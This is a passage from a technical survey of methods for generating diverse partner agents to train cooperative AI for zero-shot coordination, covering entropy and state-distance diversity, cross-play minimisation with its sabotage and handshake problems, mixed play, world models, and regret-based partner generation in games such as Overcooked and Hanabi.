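|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left 90% of the time, right 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
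| Two identical coin-flippers | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three pairs all score ln 2, the highest possible value. One of these pairs is two identical coin-flippers, so a high score does not prove that the partners differ.

The game's reward often separates these cases. If the two actions lead to two meeting points, a partner that chooses at random meets its own copy half the time, while one that always goes left meets its own copy every time. The full objective then favours having one partner that always goes left and another that always goes right, at any positive α. The reward doesn't separate the cases when acting randomly doesn't lower it, such as when a chef is waiting for soup to cook.

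A large bonus probably made all five partners act nearly at random in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the population's entropy was 0.988 without the bonus, 1.151 with α at 0.01, and 1.791 with α at 0.04. Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum is ln 6, or 1.792, and with α at 0.04 the average policy chose among them almost uniformly. Five partners that each stuck to one action per state could not have exceeded ln 5, or 1.609, so at least some of the entropy came from randomness within partners. The team used 0.01 for this kitchen, which raised the entropy only a little.

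Subtracting the average entropy leaves only the divergence, which is zero for the coin-flippers. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) writes TrajeDi's undiscounted objective in this form, and *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) rewards the single-step divergence directly. The single-step divergence is the mutual information between a partner's identity and its action, given the state. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) uses it to keep a single agent's skills distinct.

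### Different movements, same strategy

Even without the randomness, the remaining differences may not matter. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that these statistical measures ignore the task's reward, so two chefs who differ only in their routes to the same pot count as diverse. All four inventors of TrajeDi later co-wrote *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), which acknowledges that policies can satisfy such an objective by differing at a single time step. Discounting reduces this problem, but two chefs who differ at every step may still be following the same plan.

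*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing policies by the states they visit instead of the actions they take. Its example is a five-by-five grid that an agent crosses from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two policies zigzag down the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. Most people would call the two zigzags similar, yet the trajectory divergence between them is ln 2, the same as between a zigzag and the edge route. The single-step version wrongly rates the zigzags as the more different pair, with 1/2 against 1/8, probably because they keep meeting at the same squares and leaving in different directions. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of visited squares would have to move to match the other, is 5.7 between the zigzags and 11.3 between a zigzag and the edge route.

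In general, their measure averages a function of the distance between states the two policies visit. They turn this into a bonus for reaching states far from those of earlier policies, which ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise. On a football simulator, they trained four policies per scenario and counted the different passing routes the policies used. One comparison kept their training procedure but replaced state distance with a measure based on actions. The figures are averages over three seeds.

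| Scenario | State distance | Action measure | Different seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The action measure did worst in the scenarios with eleven players a side. A player far from the ball can act at random, which raises an action-based score without affecting the attack. State distance ignores actions that have no effect, but it would still count wandering around an empty part of the pitch as a difference. It also needs a good description of the state, such as the positions of the players and ball. According to the method's paper, results may suffer when the agent has only images.

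Physical distance is also a poor measure of how some conventions differ. Two Hanabi teams could give opposite meanings to the same hint and still build the same five stacks. The football results count strategies but do not measure how well a cooperator trained with them would play with strangers, so they are better evidence that state distance finds visibly different play than that it prepares agents for new partners. Teiletche and colleagues move further from actions by measuring diversity on written descriptions of strategies.

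### Training partners together or one at a time

A diversity bonus with a fixed weight does not guarantee any particular level of diversity, because training may give up a little diversity for a little more reward. A constraint is stronger because it requires the distance D between any two policies to be at least some threshold δ. Training M policies together then involves M(M − 1)/2 constraints, one for each pair, which is 6 for four policies and 45 for ten. All of them have to hold while every policy is still changing, so moving a policy away from one may bring it too close to another.

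Training ten policies one at a time still involves 45 constraints in total, but each policy has only one for every policy trained before it, so no run has more than nine. The earlier policies are frozen, which gives the new one fixed targets to avoid. Training this way also takes less memory. Fu and colleagues could not train four policies together in the two larger football scenarios on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

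Fu and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a simple game where a single agent earns 1 for reaching any landmark, training as many policies as there were landmarks. With four landmarks, joint training found 2.0 different landmarks on average and one-at-a-time training found 3.5. With five, joint training found 2.2 and one-at-a-time training found 4.5. Policies that each picked a landmark at random would find about 2.7 of four and 3.4 of five, so joint training did worse than chance despite its diversity constraints. They attribute this to unstable training, which converged only when the policies explored very little.

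Choosing one policy at a time is greedy, and an early choice can block better combinations later. Fu and colleagues limit this loss by proving that if the greedy method uses a threshold of δ/2, its policies earn at least as much total reward as the best jointly trained set with threshold δ.

1. Take the best joint set, whose members are all at least δ apart. A policy that the greedy method has already chosen can be closer than δ/2 to at most one member. If it were that close to two, those two would be less than δ apart.
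2. When the greedy method makes its i-th choice, the i − 1 earlier choices therefore rule out at most i − 1 members of the joint set.
3. At least one of the i best members is still available, so the i-th choice earns at least as much as the i-th best member. Adding these up over all M choices gives the result.

The first step requires D to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two policies is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This holds for the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence but not for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof also assumes that each training run finds the best policy its constraints allow, which reinforcement learning rarely does.

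Fu and colleagues enforce the threshold with an adjustable weight on each constraint, which rises while the new policy is too close to an earlier one and falls once it is far enough away. When they fixed the weights, the method found only one strategy in the three-against-one football scenario and did not converge in the other two. Training policies sequentially can take more wall-clock time than training them jointly, even with the same total number of samples.

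## Training partners to be incompatible with one another

A minimum distance between policies helps only if the distance measures something that matters to a teammate. The measures described so far compare actions, episodes or visited states, whereas cross-play minimisation uses the game's score. It trains each new partner to do well with a copy of itself and badly with every earlier partner. A chef who only takes a different route to the same pot still works well with the earlier chefs, so this training does not favour that kind of variation.

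### The objective and where it comes from

Suppose we have trained partners π₁ to πₙ₋₁ and frozen them. The next partner πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − λ × max J(πₙ, πₖ), with the maximum taken over the earlier partners πₖ.

The objective for a new partner has two terms. The first is its self-play score, and the second is its cross-play score with the earlier partner it works best with, multiplied by a weight λ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* derives this objective from coverage.

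1. Pair each stranger with the population member that does best with it, and average these best scores over the partner distribution.
2. Adding πₙ to the population cannot lower any stranger's best score.
3. For a stranger who plays exactly like πₙ, the best score was max J(πₙ, πₖ) and is now at least J(πₙ, πₙ).
4. The average therefore rises by at least p(πₙ) × [J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, πₖ)], where p(πₙ) is the probability of meeting such a stranger.

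The expression in square brackets is the objective with λ = 1. Training leaves out p(πₙ) because nobody knows it. This is a serious omission because a partner that no stranger resembles adds nothing to coverage, however large the bracketed expression is.

If λ is too small, training can favor copies over new conventions. With λ = 0.5, a copy of a convention worth 1 point scores 0.5, while an entirely new convention worth 0.4 scores 0.4, so training would return the copy. A very large λ can make training unstable, because the updates that raise the self-play score conflict with those that lower the cross-play score.

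### Why a low score is better evidence than different movements

The bound from the first section guarantees that a cooperator scores similarly with similar partners. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* states the reverse as a corollary. If a cooperator's score with a second partner is below (1 − ε) times its score with the first, the two partners are more than ε apart. For example, if a cooperator earns 100 points with one partner and 30 with another, the partners differ substantially. Partners that move differently, however, can still give the cooperator similar scores.

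Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, describe two partners as superficially different if the same policy is a best response to both. A cooperator that has trained with one of them learns nothing new from the other.

Blind Bandits, a game from the paper that derived the objective, shows how this affects training. Two players each make k moves, left or right, without seeing each other's moves. They score S if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left. They score a larger amount, G, only if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and every other move is left. With k = 3, sixteen sequences of six moves earn S, and one earns G.

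A method that rewards different actions can satisfy its objective with two of the sixteen. Over ten seeds, a baseline that adds a Kullback–Leibler term to the training objective almost always did this, producing two partners that both earned S. They were fully compatible with each other, but neither could work with a partner aiming for G. With cross-play minimisation at λ = 1, a second partner scores S − S = 0 if it earns S and G − 0 = G if it earns G, and it consistently learned to earn G.

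### LIPO, BRDiv and minimum coverage sets

The best-known version of the objective is LIPO ("learning incompatible policies"). In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, and use this to justify compatibility as a measure of diversity. They train all the partners simultaneously. Their method found more solutions than the baselines in several multi-goal games, and in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, its populations made cooperators more robust.

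BRDiv (Best-Response Diversity) trains a separate network cᵢ as the best response to each partner πᵢ. It arranges the scores J(cⱼ, πᵢ) in a K-by-K table and rewards high scores on the diagonal, where each partner plays with its own best response, and low scores everywhere else. LIPO penalises compatibility with only the most compatible earlier partner, while BRDiv adds up the gaps between diagonal and off-diagonal scores over all pairs.

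Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three games. The simplest is a five-by-five grid in which two agents must meet at a corner. Two corners are worth 1 point and the other two are worth 0.75, so a cooperator might still encounter a partner that prefers a lower-scoring corner. They trained four partners in this game for 16 million steps. They also trained six partners in a foraging game and eight in a cooking game, using 200 million steps for each game. Cooperators trained with BRDiv partners scored higher with unfamiliar teammates than those trained with partners from action- and trajectory-based methods. The unfamiliar teammates were all close to optimal, so the tests give little evidence of how the cooperators would do with beginners.

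Both methods leave open how many partners are enough. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) answer this in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible teammate, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would break this property. In the single-try game with ten meeting points, the ten policies "go to point 1" to "go to point 10" form a minimum coverage set. A teammate who chooses at random needs no extra member, because going to its most likely point is a best response. The ideal partner population has one partner for each policy in the set, chosen so that the policy is that partner's best response.

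Finding the set exactly is hopeless in most games. Even in the five-by-five grid, two agents can occupy 625 combinations of squares, and with five actions there are 5⁶²⁵ deterministic policies without memory. The paper therefore looks for K pairs of partners and best responses that maximise the total score under two kinds of constraint:

- J(cᵢ, πᵢ) ≥ J(cⱼ, πᵢ) + τ, so that partner i does better with its own best response than with any other pair's;
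- J(cᵢ, πᵢ) ≥ J(cᵢ, πⱼ) + τ, so that best response i does better with its own partner than with any other pair's.

The threshold τ is a small positive number that rules out duplicates. The L-BRDiv algorithm adjusts a weight on each constraint during training, much as Fu and colleagues did for distances. Eight pairs need 112 weights, all of which the algorithm sets itself.

The constraints can find conventions that maximizing a sum of scores would miss. Suppose two players score 1 point for meeting at A or B and 0.5 for meeting at C. Because C is near A, they score 0.4 if one goes to A and the other to C. Every other combination scores 0. The BRDiv total is 10.9 for three partners that go to A, B and C, but 11 for two that go to A and one that goes to B, so the redundant population scores higher. The constraints reject the duplicate, because its best response does as well with the original,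 and accept the partner that goes to C for any τ up to 0.1. In this example, a cooperator that never learned to go to C would lose only 0.1 point with a partner who goes there, so the omission matters little unless such partners are common. According to Rahman and colleagues, L-BRDiv produced more robust cooperators than earlier methods across a broader range of two-player games, with less tuning.

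### Handshakes

A partner can lower its cross-play score without changing its convention, by recognising when it is playing with an earlier partner and then playing badly. The opening signal that makes this possible is called a handshake.

1. One chef begins by putting a plate in a strange place, which costs a few steps.
2. In self-play the other chef is a copy that has learned to pick the plate up. An earlier partner has never learned this, so it carries on fetching onions.
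3. If the plate disappears, the first chef cooks normally, since soups raise its training score in self-play.
4. If the plate stays where it is, the game must be cross-play, where every soup lowers its training score. The chef stops working or gets in the way.

Self-play never reaches the situation in the last step, so sabotage there doesn't lower the self-play score. The two partners' cross-play score is near zero, even though they may cook in exactly the same way.

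A copy of a known convention with a handshake added can even outscore a new convention. Suppose the known convention delivers 10 soups and a different one delivers 9. With λ = 1, a plain copy of the known convention scores 10 − 10 = 0, and the different convention scores 9 − 0 = 9. A copy that loses half a soup to a handshake scores 9.5 − 0 = 9.5. Because the objective omits p(πₙ), it rewards this copy even though a real stranger is unlikely to use that particular signal.

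*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* measured the problem directly. Its baseline, a simplified form of LIPO, trained agents in self-play for three quarters of the games and with a fixed earlier agent, under reversed rewards, for the rest. The new agents appeared perfectly incompatible with the earlier agent, scoring about 23.9 in self-play and essentially 0 with it. But in games with the earlier agents, they knowingly played between 1.1 and 2.4 unplayable cards per game, depending on which agent they had trained against. They also did this about 1.6 times per game with agents they had never met, and were responsible for 2.67 of the three lost lives.

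The repair in that paper relies on Hanabi's hidden cards. At each step, training randomly chooses whether the partner is a copy or the earlier agent, then redraws the hidden cards to fit a past in which that partner made all the moves. The agent can therefore no longer infer from the history who its partner is. Deliberate bad plays fell to 0.1 per game or fewer, close to the 0.06 of a strong agent in ordinary self-play. The new agents still scored about 24 with their copies and only 1.9 to 9.1 with the agents they were meant to differ from. Each new agent required a hierarchy of seven policies with their own models of the hidden cards, and this much computation makes the method hard to use for large populations. The method also cannot help in the original Overcooked, which has no hidden information to redraw.

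### Mixed play

CoMeDi, the method introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, adds a third kind of game, mixed play, so that situations that would otherwise reveal to an agent that it is in cross-play also occur in self-play. This removes the incentive for sabotage.

1. Pick a random step of the episode.
2. Up to that step, choose each player's action at random from either the new partner or the most compatible earlier one. Throw these steps away.
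3. From then on, let the new partner control both players, and train it to maximise the reward.

The full objective is J(πₙ, πₙ) − α × (cross-play score) + β × (mixed-play score), where α replaces λ. Now, when a chef sees that the plate hasn't moved, the rest of the game may still be self-play. Sabotage in a given situation raises the objective only if α × (how often the situation occurs in cross-play) × (the score still to be earned there) is larger than β × (how often it occurs in mixed play) × (the score still to be earned there). A large enough β removes the incentive to sabotage.

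The CoMeDi team tested this in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions. On each of two turns, both must move one or two positions left or right, and they earn 1 point for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so doing it clearly signals sabotage. The team trained one partner with ordinary self-play, then trained a second with different values of β. They also paired the second partner with a hand-written player who breaks ties by going left, because the first partner favoured the right.

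| β | Self-play score | Cross-play with the first partner | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Score with the left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The best partner, trained at β = 0.5, had a perfect self-play score. Minimising cross-play alone gave a lower cross-play score but a worse partner. β = 1 was too high, and the second partner earned a perfect score with the first in 24% of games. The right weight depends on the game, so the team suggests raising β until the average score in the self-play half of mixed games is slightly below half the ordinary self-play score.

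Mixed play assumes that repeating a handshake carries a penalty. If partners can signal at every step without one, a policy can signal again after the switch and sabotage the game whenever its partner doesn't answer. CoMeDi gives no theoretical guarantee about the quality of its partners.

### CoMeDi with people

The team trained eight CoMeDi partners per kitchen and a cooperator that combined self-play with imitation of all eight. They recruited 25 people online to play 40-second rounds with four agents in two Overcooked kitchens. The other three agents came from plain self-play, from a population trained to act differently, and from cross-play minimisation without mixed play.

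| Agent | Dishes served, Coordination Ring | Dishes served, Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Cross-play minimisation only | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Plain self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi beat each of the other agents by a statistically significant margin in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, where chefs have to agree on a direction to avoid colliding, it also beat an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 dishes with a separate group of eight people. That result is less certain (p = 0.045), and it depends on one expert. The comparison with the action-based population is also somewhat unfair, because some of that population's partners served no dishes in self-play.

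The team trained a classifier to assign each situation in the human games to one of the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one plain self-play found, while three mostly followed the eighth and two the third. In Cramped Room, 16 people mostly followed the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth. Nobody there mostly followed the first, so a population that stopped at one partner would have missed the most common styles.

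The cooperator has no memory, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke the rhythm they had established. Its advantage was also less consistent when its partners were simulated. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef works in a separate area, a plain self-play agent served 4.52 dishes with a partner trained on human data, while the CoMeDi agent served 2.94.

### What each extra partner costs

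Each new partner must play with all the earlier ones to find the most compatible. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, count the batches of games needed per training iteration when the population has m members. LIPO needs m batches, and CoMeDi needs m + 1 because of mixed play. If every partner trains for the same number of iterations, a population of eight takes 36 units of play with LIPO, 43 with CoMeDi and 8 with independent self-play. For 20 partners, the figures are 210, 229 and 20. With LIPO and CoMeDi, the total grows roughly with the square of the population size.

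Memory use also grows, because CoMeDi trains a separate network to predict the score of each pairing, or 64 networks for eight partners. However, it trains partners one at a time, so new ones can be added to an existing population without retraining. The regret methods in the next section avoid these growing requirements by comparing each new partner with the current cooperator instead of with every earlier partner.

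### Replacing real games with simulated ones

Loo and colleagues aim to reduce this computation with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in the game from the players' actions. Once it is accurate, partners can practise inside it without playing real games. Their method, XPM-WM, first trains the world model together with one self-play partner. It then trains each further partner on simulated self-play and cross-play, while a constant stream of real games keeps the model up to date. XPM-WM stores those real games and uses their scores to find the most compatible earlier partner, so it doesn't have to play new games with every earlier partner at each iteration.

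XPM-WM does not need mixed play because its simulations can start from any state. It stores states from real cross-play games and starts short simulated self-play games from them, 15 steps long in Overcooked. If a stored state contains the unmoved plate, the new partner will encounter that plate while playing with its own copy and earning positive reward, as in mixed play. CoMeDi gets only one starting state from each mixed-play game and discards the earlier states, whereas XPM-WM can start simulations from every state in a stored cross-play game, which may have 400 states in Overcooked.

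Loo and colleagues support this with a short proof. If the model is accurate, both methods start self-play from states that cross-play can reach and then follow the same policy, so they visit the same set of states. The proof doesn't cover how often each state comes up, which also affects whether sabotage is worthwhile, so the experiment is the more important evidence.

The experiment used a game in which two particles earn reward for meeting at one of four landmarks. The researchers added a boundary that ends the episode if either particle crosses it, so a partner could sabotage the game by leaving. They trained eight partners with each method and paired each partner with all the earlier ones. Here, the simulated version used the game's exact equations instead of a learned model.

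| Method | Share of cross-play games with sabotage | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 0.59 | 2.12 | −130.65 |
| CoMeDi | 0.09 | 30.67 | −114.01 |
| Simulated self-play from cross-play states | 0.011 | 21.50 | −114.50 |

The averages include a zero for the first partner, which has no earlier partners to sabotage. Without that zero, LIPO's average rises to 0.67. LIPO's second and third partners left the area in every cross-play game, even though unused landmarks remained. CoMeDi's first six partners never sabotaged, but the seventh and eighth did so in 17.5% and 57% of their games. This may be partly because the game has only four landmarks, so a population of eight was bound to run out of new conventions. The simulated version sabotaged least, but its self-play score was 30% below CoMeDi's.

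Loo and colleagues report that, in all five Overcooked kitchens, XPM-WM needed at most a third as many real game steps as CoMeDi to train eight partners. Their settings for Coordination Ring show why XPM-WM needs fewer steps. Its first phase takes 60 million steps and each later partner takes 3 million, while CoMeDi uses 6 million steps for each kind of game and each earlier partner. The totals below, in millions of steps, are calculated from these settings.

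| Partners | CoMeDi | XPM-WM | Independent self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 63 | 12 |
| 4 | 78 | 69 | 24 |
| 8 | 258 | 81 | 48 |
| 20 | 1,374 | 117 | 120 |

XPM-WM needs fewer total environment steps than CoMeDi from the fourth partner on, but it doesn't match independent seeds until about the twentieth. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computing time. Training the world model took much longer than training the first partner with the other methods, though later partners were quicker. Overcooked runs very fast on a graphics processor, so saving steps should help more in games that are slow to simulate.

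The resulting partners scored well by the method's own measure, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Averaged over the five kitchens, they served 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play, compared with 9.35 and 2.80 for CoMeDi and 8.95 and 1.32 for LIPO. But successful sabotage also produces a wide gap, and the researchers counted sabotage only in the landmark game because it is hard to define in a kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score was 0.03 dishes. One person can make soup alone there, so a score that low means the chefs either blocked each other almost completely or stopped trying.

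Cooperators trained with the three populations did about equally well with unfamiliar partners, serving 5.80 dishes on average for XPM-WM, 5.66 for LIPO and 5.11 for CoMeDi. They also scored similarly with 40 people who each played 20 games. LIPO's result is surprising because cross-play minimisation without mixed play did so badly with people in Coordination Ring in the CoMeDi study. The cooperators may explain the difference. Loo and colleagues used one with memory that learned by playing with the partners, so it could learn to work around a saboteur, whereas the CoMeDi team's cooperator had no memory and imitated its partners' moves. If so, sabotage wastes training time but does less harm to the final agent than one might expect from its frequency.

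A world model does not suit every way of generating partners. When Loo and colleagues used one with Fictitious Co-Play, the cooperator matched the ordinary version, with 6.18 dishes against 5.97. With the maximum-entropy method, the score fell from 6.25 to 3.38. They suggest that small errors in each simulated state distort the estimated action probabilities of every earlier partner, and that these errors add up in the entropy bonus. The designer also has to list events such as picking up a bowl, since a version of the model that predicted only the total reward learned no useful policy in Coordination Ring. Because new partners practise inside the model, they may drift towards situations it already predicts well, although they are meant to find conventions that earlier partners never used.

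## Generating the partners that the current agent handles worst

Cross-play minimisation builds the whole partner population before the cooperator starts to learn, so it may use a long training run to produce a partner that the cooperator would have handled well anyway. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025; revised December 2026) alternates between the two stages instead. It trains one partner to expose a weakness in the current cooperator, trains the cooperator with that partner, and then looks for the next weakness.

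### Cooperative regret and the training loop

Cooperative regret is the return a partner π gets with its best response, BR(π), minus the return it gets with the cooperator c:

regret(c, π) = J(BR(π), π) − J(c, π).

If a partner can earn 100 points with its best response but earns only 30 with the cooperator, the regret is 70. Training partners to minimise the cooperator's score would be simpler, but a partner can do that by blocking a doorway for the whole game. Such a partner also scores zero with its best response, so its regret is zero.

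Each round of ROTATE has three steps.

1. Freeze the cooperator and start two new networks from random weights, one for the partner and one for its best response. Train the best response to score highly with the partner, and the partner to maximise regret.
2. Add the partner to a buffer that holds all the partners from earlier rounds.
3. Train the cooperator, which has a memory, with partners drawn uniformly from the buffer.

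Wang and colleagues draw partners uniformly because favouring the hardest ones could fill the cooperator's training with partners for which it can't reduce its regret. In the single-try game with ten meeting points, for example, any cooperator has high regret with most partners. If the cooperator forgets a convention, the first step can generate it again. Without the buffer, the cooperator scored lower in five of six tasks.

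### Why plain regret rewards sabotage

A partner can have high regret simply because it plays badly. In one small game from the paper, the cooperator picks A or B and the partner picks X or Y. If the partner picks X, the pair scores 5 either way. If it picks Y, the pair scores 1 with A and 0 with B. The regret of X is always 0, and the regret of Y is the probability that the cooperator picks B. A partner that maximises regret therefore picks Y, although every cooperator scores lower with Y than with X.

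Plain regret can also reward a partner that plays well at first and then makes the game unwinnable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a kitchen with a narrow corridor. It cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it makes a safety stop that lasts for the rest of the episode. Its best response keeps clear and never triggers the stop, so the two score highly together. A cooperator that has not learned to keep clear triggers the stop and scores almost nothing. The stop therefore raises the regret without lowering the robot's score with its best response. The rest of such an episode is useless as practice for the cooperator, because no action can get a dish out of the blocked kitchen.

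A robot could also learn to stop from an objective that rewards safety. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the training objective, which must reward the partner for making some states hopeless for any teammate.

### Adding a competence weight

The first repair adds the partner's best score to its objective, with a weight w:

regret(c, π) + w × J(BR(π), π).

Theorem 1 says how competent the resulting partner must be. Let "best" be the highest score that any partner can reach with its best response, and "worst" the lowest score that any partner can give the current cooperator. A partner that maximises the objective satisfies

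J(BR(π), π) ≥ (w × best + worst) / (w + 1).

The proof is short.

1. The most competent partner has a regret of at least zero, so its objective is at least w × best.
2. The partner that maximises the objective must do at least as well. Writing S for its score with its best response and X for its score with the cooperator, S − X + w × S ≥ w × best.
3. X is at least "worst", so (1 + w) × S ≥ w × best + worst. Dividing by 1 + w gives the result.

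If the best score is 100, the worst is 0 and the weight is 1, the partner's competence is at least 50. Raising that minimum to 80 takes a weight of 4, and raising it to 90 takes 9.

The guarantee reduces the reward for finding new conventions. The objective equals (1 + w) × S − X, so a competence weight of 4 has the same effect as cutting the penalty on the cooperator's score to a fifth. Suppose one partner follows a new convention that earns at most 79, and the cooperator scores 0 with it. Its objective is 79 + 4 × 79 = 395. A partner with which the cooperator already earns a perfect score of 100 has zero regret and an objective of 400. Training would therefore favor the familiar partner, from which the cooperator learns nothing.

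### Measuring regret from every visited state

Theorem 1 covers only games played from the start, so the halting robot satisfies it. The second repair also measures regret and competence from states in the middle of games. The partner plays four kinds of game:

- with its best response, from the start;
- with the cooperator, from the start;
- with its best response, from states it reached with the cooperator;
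- with the cooperator, from states it reached with its best response.

The full objective is twice the average regret over the visited states, plus two competence terms. Half of the visited states come from games with the cooperator and half from games with the best response. The weight w₁ applies to competence in states that the partner reached with the cooperator, and w₂ to competence in states that it reached with its best response. Stopping now lowers the robot's objective, because training sends the best response into the blocked kitchen, where it can't earn anything either. Handshakes also become harder, because the cooperator takes over games in which the partner has already received its signal.

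Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to these states. With W = w₁ + w₂, the partner's average competence over the states it visits is at least (W × best + 2 × worst) / (W + 2), where "best" and "worst" are now averages over visited states. If the best is 100 and the worst is 0, two weights of 4 give a bound of 80. Because the bound applies only to the average, a partner can meet it and still sabotage in some states. Suppose the best score is 100 and the worst is 0 in every state, and both weights are 1, so the bound is 50. A partner that scores 100 in the states it reaches with its best response and 0 in those it reaches with the cooperator averages exactly 50, which meets the bound. Weights of 4 rule this partner out because they raise the bound to 80.

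Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem shows that the cooperator learns better from competent partners. Both theorems also assume that training finds the partner that maximizes the objective. In the foraging task described below, 2 of 30 generated partners did nothing and always scored zero, although the weights guaranteed an average competence of about 80% of the best.

Regret is also only an estimate, because the best response is a trained network. As a check, the team retrained best responses to five partners in the Counter Circuit kitchen with twice the training budget. The average difference in score was under 1 point, but one new response scored 23 points higher than the original and another scored 29 points lower. Regret in this kitchen typically peaked between 25 and 50 points, so the error for a single partner can be as large as the weakness that training is meant to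 find.

### The sabotage game

Wang and colleagues built a small game to test whether the repairs prevent sabotage. Two players choose H, T or S on each of five turns and see everything that has happened. H and T lead to two cooperative outcomes. If either player chooses S, both lose a point and the game ends. The game has 341 states in which a player can still act.

Partners trained on plain regret from the start of the game chose S almost every time in more than a third of these states, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. Adding a competence weight of 5 to plain regret still left an average 21% chance of sabotage. With regret measured from every visited state, w₁ = 3 alone removed sabotage entirely, while w₂ = 5 alone left 8%.

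Sabotage seems to matter less in the larger games, where adding the competence weight to plain regret narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of six tasks, even when no games started from intermediate states.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

The six tasks were the five standard Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, in which two agents on a seven-by-seven grid must lift each of three apples together. Each task had 9 to 13 held-out partners, which came from self-play with different seeds and reward shaping, from BRDiv, and from hand-written programs. The table gives the average score with these partners. Foraging scores are the percentage of food eaten.

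| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 186.2 | 258.6 |

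PAIRED maximises plain regret, trains all three agents together and keeps no buffer. Minimax Return uses ROTATE's loop but trains each partner to minimise the cooperator's score. ROTATE did best in five tasks, though its lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination.

The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play is less even. The other methods had total budgets of 240 to 440 million environment steps, depending on the task, while the listed settings for Fictitious Co-Play add up to 106 to 208 million. Its population was already slightly larger than the original 96 partners, so it's unclear how much a larger budget would have helped.

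Minimax Return performed best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef's half of the kitchen has everything needed to make soup. A hostile partner can't reduce the score to zero there, so the cooperator learns to work alone. This is a good strategy in that kitchen, though it would be better for the chef nearer the delivery point to serve while the other loads the pots. In Forced Coordination, where neither chef can finish a soup alone, Minimax Return came last.

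With its worst partner in each kitchen, ROTATE's cooperator earned only 34% to 56% of the highest score known for that partner. This was still the best worst-case result in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages. With a human proxy, the cooperator earned 61% to 87% of the score the proxy gets with a copy of itself. CoMeDi scored slightly higher with the proxy in two kitchens but earned only 43% in Asymmetric Advantages. Wang and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

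The team grouped the Counter Circuit partners by behaviour and watched a typical partner from each group. They found six conventions, including passing onions across the counter, receiving them and delivering the soup, and cooking alone by the left-hand path. None involved blocking or hoarding. To test for handshakes, the team also replaced a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. A partner that relied on a handshake would suddenly stop cooperating once enough actions were random, but scores fell smoothly, from 141 with no random actions to 128 at 30% and 16 at 100%.

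### Requiring partners to be rational

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, define self-sabotage as behaviour, produced by an added training objective, that goes against the agent's own interest in the underlying game. They address it by requiring a partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. Within that constraint, the partner may pursue any adversarial objective, such as lowering another agent's score.

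The following game shows the effect. One player picks a row and the other a column, and both receive the score in the cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two real conventions are A with C and B with E. Cross-play minimisation instead finds A with D and B with E. Switching from C to D lowers the first pair's self-play score by 0.1 and lowers the score against a player of B from 0 to −1. Mixed play works by stopping partners from recognising cross-play, so it doesn't prevent this in a game with only one move, where there is nothing to recognise. The rationality constraint excludes D, since C scores higher whichever row the other player picks.

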